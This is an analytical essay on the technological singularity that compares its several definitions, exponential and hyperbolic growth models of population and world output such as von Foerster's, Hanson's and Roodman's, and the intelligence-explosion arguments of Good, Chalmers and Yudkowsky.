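# The technological singularity and the acceleration of technological power: whether they can be separated, and what each implies for planning

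## What is meant by a technological singularity and by extrapolating a trend

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point or period when technological change departs from its earlier pattern, in most versions because machines more intelligent than people begin to drive it. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) traces the idea to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Most of today's versions come from later writers. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) described machines that design better machines in a runaway loop. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a point after which people's models of the future stop working. The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) described accelerating progress that ends with people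 merging with their computers.

In 2026 the word "singularity" became common among company executives. Jeremy Kahn (2026) collected their statements in *Welcome to the singularity*, an article in *Fortune*. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that it had arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was only in its "foothills". Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, a news article from July, pointed out that the executives were using the same word for different positions.

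The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that none of them had defined the singularity. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, people merging with AI, and a future nobody can foresee, and judged that the world met none of these. His reasons depend on the definition. For example, people can still switch the machines off, which is evidence against a loss of control but has no bearing on whether progress is speeding up.

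### Four claims in one word

A lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave to the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 is a good specimen of current usage. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, printed the text. He defines the singularity as AI raising the pace of science and technology until people find it hard to keep up, and declares that it "is here". He cites new abilities, such as AI systems proposing solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. He expects the pace of science as a whole to rise. He says that AI now contributes to its own development, and he quotes Vinge on the point where "our models must be discarded". Those are four separate claims:

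- Technological power grows: people and their machines can bring about, or destroy, more than they could before.
- The growth is speeding up.
- A feedback loop through machine intelligence drives the speeding up.
- Beyond some point, prediction fails.

Any of these can hold without the next. Technological power can grow at a steady pace, without accelerating. Growth can accelerate with no machine intelligence involved, as in a model by the economist Michael Kremer, where larger populations contain more inventors, whose inventions support still larger populations. A self-improvement loop can exist but produce only small gains. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Prediction can fail even in an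 ordinary market if supply and demand interact chaotically, so that small errors about the present grow into large ones about next year.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted the discussion into three schools, one of which he belongs to. He gave a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of the *accelerating change* school is that technological change feeds on itself rather than proceeding linearly, as people intuitively assume, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of the claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

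The *event horizon* school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. It holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent as that mind. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

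The *intelligence explosion* school holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds build even smarter ones. The school's strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

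Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion, which holds that progress after that arrival would run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old curve. The latter two claims also look hard to reconcile with each other, because "superintelligence will follow quickly" is itself a forecast about what superhuman minds will do. A smooth trend that continued undisturbed after machines had overtaken people would therefore support the first school's strong claim and count against the other two, so evidence this specific cannot support "the singularity" in general.

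### Longer and shorter lists

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
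| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into being |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up |
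| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date |

Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find the last of these plausible. The inflexion point marks the end of acceleration, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by a singularity. Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition with no argument attached. Sandberg agrees with him that the main groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion.

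He also observes that researchers who fit curves to centuries of data on population, output or inventions assume that the singularity grows out of a large process already under way. Such data can bear on accelerating change, but they probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because a loop that starts only when machines can do research leaves no trace in earlier figures.

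Unlike Sandberg, who lists many meanings, Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looks for what the careful accounts share. He defines the singularity as the combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. Superintelligence means minds, whether machines or biologically enhanced people, so far beyond human ones that measures such as IQ lose their meaning. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history. Eden takes the word "singularity" to come more from black holes than from mathematics. On his account, people today cannot see past the arrival of superintelligence, just as outside observers cannot see past a black hole's event horizon.

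The sum is stricter than Sandberg's list, since several entries there lack one or two of the three parts. It also makes it easier to identify which part people disagree about. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity. Someone with this view can expect enormous change and still think "singularity" is the wrong word for it.

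### Extending a curve

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by extending a curve fitted to past data, without a model of what causes the curve. Moore's law is the standard example. Walsh notes that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975. A forecaster can extend that line without knowing anything about chip factories, but the forecast won't account for manufacturing problems that could slow the doubling.

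Two kinds of curve dominate the discussion. In exponential growth, a quantity $x$ grows in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = gx$$

Here $t$ is time and $g$ is a constant growth rate. The solution is $x(t) = x_0 e^{gt}$, where $x_0$ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant at about $0.69/g$, so at 7% a year the quantity doubles roughly every ten years, whatever its size. It eventually exceeds any finite level but remains finite at every date.

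In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^{1+\varepsilon}, \quad \varepsilon > 0$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ expresses how strongly growth feeds on itself beyond simple proportion. Each small gain $dx$ takes a time of $dx/(kx^{1+\varepsilon})$. Adding up these times from $x_0$ to infinity gives a finite total:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon k x_0^{\varepsilon}}$$

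The formula gives an infinite value at the date $t^*$, which is the finite-time singularity. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the equation is the exponential one again, and the same sum has no finite total.

Suppose one quantity doubles every 10 years. Another also takes 10 years to double the first time, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The second quantity grows hyperbolically, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a starting growth rate of 5% a year, so $t^* = 1/0.05 = 20$ years.

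| Size relative to the start | Years elapsed, constant doubling time | Years elapsed, halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 10 |
| 4 times | 20 | 15 |
| 8 times | 30 | 17.5 |
| 1,024 times | 100 | 19.98 |
| Infinite | Never | 20 |

The two quantities are equal after the first doubling. The hyperbolic quantity reaches a thousand times its starting size about a week before the twenty years end.

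Using such a model does not require believing in the infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on them does. Their users expect the formula to fail at some time before $t^*$ and hope that it fits well for a while. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) distinguishes two readings of the date. Some authors take it as the point where the model stops applying, so that growth must slow down beforehand, while others, especially in Big History, take it as a sign of a coming transition. A past case gives some reason for caution about the second reading. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and put the resulting date, Friday 13 November 2026, in the title of their paper. According to Sandberg, population stopped following that curve around 1970.

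The case also shows that a singularity can be an extrapolation. Von Foerster's hyperbola was a fitted curve, as Moore's law is, but there was no reason to expect its fit to last.

People often overlook curves that grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, the measure would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is such a curve. A rising growth rate therefore does not establish that a curve is heading for a finite-time singularity.

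### An exponential has no special point

Exponential growth does not imply a singularity, though many people who predict one argue only from it. Walsh objects that $2^t$ has no mathematical singularity, whereas $1/(1-t)$ has one at $t = 1$. The exponential has none because it multiplies by the same factor over every ten-year period, so it looks the same from every point. The "knee" where a plotted exponential seems to take off is an artifact of the plot, and it moves when you change the scale of the axes.

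Walsh adds that the shape of a growth curve depends on the measure used, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line. This matters for intelligence because it has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so it is equally correct to say that those odds have risen exponentially. A finite-time singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

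Even that has exceptions, when one measure has an upper limit and the other does not. As a machine approaches perfect reliability, its average time between failures grows without limit, while its success rate approaches 100%. A vertical curve on a chart of time between failures may mean only that the machine has mastered a limited set of tasks.

A better argument from trends relies on a threshold. Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. Exponential growth can produce a weak singularity. If machine ability doubles every 18 months and people are 100 times ahead, machines catch up in about ten years, and each further tenfold increase in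 the gap adds about five years.

But the gap has to come from something other than the growth curve, and Kendiukhov concedes that we can learn almost nothing from exponential growth alone about whether or when the crossing will happen. The crossing doesn't require acceleration either. Sandberg points out that a machine improving linearly would also overtake people whose abilities stay the same.

The idea of a singularity could add a mechanism, a threshold, a finite date or a limit on foresight to an extrapolated trend. Each of these would need evidence that the trend alone does not provide.

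The other question is which parts of the idea of a singularity the case for stewardship depends on. Stewardship here means deliberate care for the long-run future by those who have the power to ruin it. Some arguments for caution require very little of the idea. Eden holds that the risk of AI is essentially the risk of any powerful technology and compares it with nuclear energy and genetic engineering, which requires only that technological power grows. Ord says that a tenfold speed-up of AI research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would already bring many of the dangers, because a decade of progress would arrive every year. Walsh expects no runaway growth but still wants planning for the effects of AI on work and war. It is harder to say whether the case for protecting the whole long-run future requires as little, because it may also depend on whether the danger ever ends.

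## The view that the singularity is the growth curve continued

Some writers hold that the singularity would require no break with the past, because the long-run curve of human growth already leads there. Few people dispute that growth is far faster now than it was in antiquity. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the first doublings may have taken millennia. The strongest argument for the view is that if growth has sped up as humanity has grown, anyone who expects it to stay near today's rate is predicting an exception to the pattern, and bears the burden of explaining why the acceleration would have ended for good.

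### Phases and milestones

The American historian Henry Adams gave an early version of this view. In a chapter dated 1904, "A Law of Acceleration", he used coal output to measure progress and noted that world output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay, he tried to calculate dates by dividing history into phases and supposing that each lasts, in years, the square root of the one before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electric phase would last about 17.5 years and one further phase about 4, so thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit around 2025.

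This rule's results depend on the unit of time, so better history could not have fixed it. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, the square root of which is 60, so applying the rule in months makes the electric phase last five years instead of 17.5. The coal figures were real but showed only exponential growth, and the end date came from the formula.

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. Success also attracts more money and people, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but another then takes over. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits while its price-performance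 kept improving. This answers the objection that Moore's law must end, because Kurzweil's law doesn't depend on any one kind of chip.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil calculates a date of 2045 for the singularity. He estimates the capacity of a human brain at $10^{16}$ calculations per second, which gives $10^{26}$ for ten billion people. Extending the price trend, he expects a thousand dollars to buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars of spending in one year would then buy $10^{35}$, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He expects machines to match the combined human total in the early 2030s, but he doesn't call that the singularity because the change would not yet be profound enough. The 2045 date therefore depends on the threshold he chose as well as on the exponential trend. With the threshold set at parity with human brains, the same data would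 put the singularity more than a decade earlier. The calculation also uses computing capacity as a stand-in for intelligence, which is a much bigger assumption than the price trend.

Kurzweil supports the law with a plot of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gap between successive milestones shrinks steadily towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose own list of milestones Kurzweil used, objected that such lists depend on what their compilers choose to include. Nobody has a measure that shows the inventions of writing and the internet to be steps of equal size, and recent events are more prominent in memory and in the records. Modis also argued that natural growth processes follow S-curves, whose early part is hard to distinguish from an exponential.

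The selection problem would arise if someone listed turning points from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago simply because records thin out with age. The gaps would shrink regularly towards the date of the list, whatever century it was made in. Very few dates are enough to get a singularity this way. Roodman mentions the French writer François Meyer, who in 1947 identified four upswings in human development, at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If that ratio continued, the remaining gaps would add up to about 430 years, with infinitely many upswings crowded together just before 2180.

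Kurzweil replies that he used 15 lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and a natural history museum, and that all showed the same trend. That rules out one person's whim but not a bias that all the compilers shared, and they all looked back from roughly the same date. The milestones are probably the weakest evidence for the view, and its stronger versions don't rely on them.

### The doomsday equation

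Population counts avoid the problem because nobody has to decide which people matter most. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the paper in *Science* that dated doomsday to Friday 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that this need not apply to creatures that communicate, because they can form coalitions. In the limit, a whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then form a stronger coalition, be better protected from hazards and grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and looked for the exponent that best fitted the data.

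For data they collected 24 estimates of world population, from about the time of Christ to 1958, and left out figures that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with $\varepsilon \approx 1.01$, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people alive, and each doubling uses up about half of the time that remains. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7%. The famous Friday is just 2026.87 converted into a calendar date, and the fit put an uncertainty of 5.5 years on either side of it. Roodman suspects that the three picked the date informally first and fitted the other constants around it.

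The formula's value for the start of 2020 is 179 billion divided by 6.74, which is the 6.87 years that remained raised to the power 0.99. The table compares the formula's values with United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
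| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

For thirty years after publication, the formula's population estimates were slightly too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the formula's estimate in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The estimates then quickly became far too high. For 7 October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, but there are about 8.3 billion. The forecast has already failed, and its stated uncertainty doesn't explain the error. Even with doomsday 5.5 years later and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion for 2020.

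The good match in 1990 was misleading because the growth rate had departed from the curve long before the total did. World population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s, faster than the formula required, which pushed the actual total above the formula's. From about the mid-1970s, actual growth was slower than the formula's, but the excess took another twenty years to disappear. This is why Sandberg can date the departure to around 1970 even though the totals still agreed in the early 1990s. Checking an accelerating curve against levels alone therefore detects its failure late.

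The cause was falling birth rates. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing a drop from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. He follows the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology raises the demand for educated workers, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. If Galor is right, technical progress, which had helped populations grow for two thousand years, began to reduce the number of births. The 24 data points could not have shown this because it had not yet happened on a world scale.

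Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that population would approach infinity *if* it grew as it had in the previous two millennia, and they didn't want it to. Unlike the pessimists of their day, they thought that food would keep up and that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed controlling the birth rate through a mechanism they jokingly called a "peoplo-stat", which would have cut births to about half their rate at the time, to a little over two children per family. The measures they listed from other people's suggestions included heavy taxes on larger families. Births per woman did later fall by half. Some governments used coercion, most drastically China's, but fertility also fell in many countries that never did, so the decline mostly happened without the control system they had in mind.

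They also extended the curve backwards, which gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, far longer ago than the universe's age on any estimate. They took this as a sign that the assumption of a communicating population loses its meaning in the deep past, and they could have applied the same caution to the future.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson writes that hyperbolic fits of this kind soon became infamous as warnings against taking a model too literally. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he instead fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponentials, each with its own constant doubling time. In this model, a faster mode of growth starts as a tiny part of the economy and eventually outgrows the old one. His preferred version has three modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as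 an earlier point of comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another growth mode outpaced industry by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing is much less definite. If industry had lasted through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the abstract of the December 2000 revision, Hanson says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

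Output never becomes infinite in this model, and the model fits the history well. A sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Hanson also fitted the four-exponential version to data ending in 1900. It predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise.

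The forecast rests on only two or three past transitions. Adding exponentials will also improve the fit to almost any rising curve, since each one brings its own level and rate. The preferred version has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but when Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. He explained the gap by saying that the economy was in the middle of a slow transition to the faster rate. Output then took 19 years to double after 2000, so there is no sign of that transition so far.

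### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, brought the hyperbola back with better statistics. Earlier fits had treated the ups and downs of history as errors scattered around a smooth curve. But a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and so changes all later growth. Roodman built such shocks into the process. His equation, put informally, is

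$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks}$$

Here $y$ is world output, $s$ reflects how much of it people invest in further growth, and $\delta$ is usually a small rate of decay. The exponent $B$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$ in the hyperbolic equation, so any value above zero makes a finite-time singularity possible.

Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data starting in 10,000 BCE. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, so the single equation fits twelve thousand years of history fairly closely. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The probability that output never becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is about $10^{-69}$. A probability that small is a result of the equation and provides very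 little evidence about the world. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite.

He has an argument from economic theory for taking the acceleration seriously. The standard growth model produces steady growth because economists assume that population or technology grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Over thousands of years this assumption makes little sense, since the number of people and the stock of ideas both depend on output. Once all the inputs depend on output and on one another, steady growth requires exact parameter values, and the model normally either decays or accelerates. Ideas push towards acceleration because any number of people can use the same one. On this reasoning, the long acceleration is easy to explain, but the steady growth of rich countries over the last two centuries is puzzling.

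But the date moves a good deal with the data. Roodman reports several variants:

| Data used | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
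| The same, with Bradford De Long's estimates of past output | 2022 |

Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 made the projected date of the singularity 16 years later (first and fourth rows), a delay almost as long as the period the new data covers. The standard error of 8 years doesn't capture this shift, because it assumes that the equation is right. The model gives 2175 when fitted to population alone, and when it is fitted to income per person, its median path reaches infinity by 6600 BCE.

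Roodman himself reports the model's failures. Relative to its predictions, output was progressively higher in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and steadily lower from 1960 onwards. These runs should not occur if the remaining deviations are pure chance.

He also asks what the infinity could mean. Output might become enormous without becoming infinite, most plausibly through AI, or it might collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated economy accelerated as before, then exhausted the resources and fell to zero. He concludes that the human system may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, offers a similar reading. They fitted a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and took it as a sign of a transition to a new kind of behaviour.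 This reading is defensible, but it gives up most of the forecast, because a change around the middle of the century could be an explosion, a collapse or a gentle levelling off.

### How much the ancient data can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel examines the claim behind all the hyperbolic fits, which he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. It holds that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. The main rival hypothesis is that growth was slow and roughly steady for most of that time, then jumped with the Industrial Revolution. Growth ends up fast under both hypotheses, but only under the first was acceleration normal throughout the period.

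The data needed to choose between them hardly exist. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, and later estimates have often copied or adjusted earlier ones. Roodman adopts uncertainty margins of 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. For dates before 1500, he fills in missing figures for income per person by assuming that income rose along with population. Garfinkel notes that estimates of China's population in the 1970s still differed by up to 15%. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range is consistent with both plain exponential growth and growth that leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel puts little weight on it because the data are so poor.

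Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends the accelerating picture, replied to him with a simple calculation in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. Since some 200 million people were alive in the year 0, the population at the start of that period would have been only about 15,000, while Roodman's series implies about four million. So growth must have sped up well before the Industrial Revolution. But much of the case for acceleration before 1500 depends on the population estimate for the year 0. Christiano shows that if this estimate is too low, and the economy only doubled in the first 1,500 years of the era, the implied growth over the earlier ten thousand years falls to about a hundredfold, which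 he finds far more plausible.

Roodman's reply in the same discussion seems right that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth was *proportional* to output, which means $B = 1$. Any $B$ above zero gives a singularity, so evidence against $B = 1$ is not evidence against $B = 0.55$. Roodman also complains that most people in the debate, Hanson included, never specify what random errors they would expect, and without this "fits better" has no exact meaning. He concedes that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and he puts significant weight on those episodes all being in the past. He adds that Hanson's episodes imply a similar outcome, because if a growth mode with a doubling time of weeks arrived, the next might follow within days and double output in seconds.

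This argument is unresolved, though better archaeology might eventually help. Garfinkel regards the two histories as at least comparably plausible. The philanthropist and writer Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

### The slowdown since the 1970s

The recent data are much better, and they fit the view less well. In *Hyperbolic growth* Christiano lists how many years world output took to double, starting from the year 0: about 1,000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, and leaving aside shocks and decay, each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the one before. After the 15-year doubling, the next should have taken ten years and the one after that seven,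 with output becoming infinite in about 2007.

Other fits end at about the same point. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) plots one divided by world output, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line. The plot is straight from the year 1000 to 1955, including during the Industrial Revolution, and then bends towards slower, roughly exponential growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes output as rising faster than a simple hyperbola, and its fit stops in 1973. Researchers who end the fit where the pattern ends can describe the past very well, but in doing so they accept that the pattern stopped.

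Defenders can answer that fifty years is a short time in a record of ten thousand years, and that growth has stalled before. Christiano accepts that decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely, but still thinks that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". But those fifty years contain more growth than most millennia did. If you measure history in doublings of output, the slowdown takes up the last two of the ten entries on Christiano's list.

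The recent steadiness of growth also has a known cause. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that growth theory and the fall in birth rates together explain both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. As birth rates fell, more output no longer led to more people, which broke the loop between population and invention that Kremer described. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that new ideas probably become harder to find, so even steady exponential growth would require a growing population. On this account, it is unsurprising that growth rates in leading economies have not risen since 1880. The account fits the evidence better than a hyperbola with a fifty-year interruption, and it explains why von Foerster's formula failed.

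A mechanism other than population could produce a growth curve of the same shape. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) models an economy in which people make new goods by combining existing ones. If no good ever disappears, the number of goods grows slowly for a long time but is certain to reach infinity at a finite date. If goods can disappear, the economy either dies out or explodes. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether this mechanism operates in the real economy.

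### A choice of curve

This version of the singularity differs from ordinary trend extrapolation only in the choice of curve. Extending an exponential from the last century gives growth of a few per cent a year indefinitely. Hanson's series of exponentials gives a sudden jump at an uncertain date, and a hyperbola reaches infinity. Even the exponential is not an entirely neutral default. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On that curve living standards keep improving, but their percentage growth falls between those dates.

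Roodman argues that even forecasters who don't believe the hyperbola should take it seriously. If it has even a small probability of being right, the expected value of future output is infinite, so a forecaster who expects stagnation should still give more weight to extreme outcomes. The advice is sensible, but the argument relies too heavily on the infinity. Roodman accepts that physical limits cap output, and with any finite cap the expected value is finite too. The weight extreme outcomes deserve then depends on their probability, and the fit alone is a poor guide to that because its predicted date for the singularity has been moving later almost as fast as time passes.

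The view's lasting contribution is probably its challenge to people who expect steady growth. They cannot just cite two centuries of it, because the growth rate has changed enormously over a longer period, for reasons economists partly understand. Davidson argues that growth steadied because the loop stopped working when richer people began to have fewer children. If that is correct, the open question is whether machines could produce ideas as additional people once did, and data from before such machines existed cannot settle it.

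## The view that the singularity is a feedback loop in research

If machines could produce ideas as additional people once did, some of those ideas would be about building better machines. A second group of writers takes the singularity to be this feedback loop, a causal mechanism that could start after decades of steady growth. It could also fail to start, or start and die out, even if growth had been speeding up for centuries.

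*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes the research feedback loop from a general economic speed-up. Its example of such a speed-up is Hanson's model of an economy staffed by software copies of human brains, where output doubles every few months even though no mind is smarter than the smartest person alive today.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The classic statement of this view is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent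 machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition guarantees only one improvement, because it describes a machine that can design a better machine. An intelligence explosion requires many further improvements whose size doesn't shrink too fast.

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out premise by premise in 2010, which makes the gap easier to locate:

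1. There will be AI, meaning machines at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, meaning machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, meaning machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers adds to each premise that the step will come fairly soon and that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines, will prevent it.

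He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise requires that people build AI by a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but having more children does not produce greater intelligence. If engineers build AI by a method with adjustable parts, such as a training procedure that works better with more computing power, they can keep adjusting that method.

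The third premise has to establish that there are many steps of improvement. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the machines are about eleven times as intelligent as the first after 25 generations. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Only the first sequence is an explosion, although every machine in both designs a better one, as in Good's argument.

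Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as an obstacle, but nobody could measure them in this form because intelligence has no agreed unit.

### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky's central question is about the same issue. He asks what returns an AI gets on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking it gains by using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

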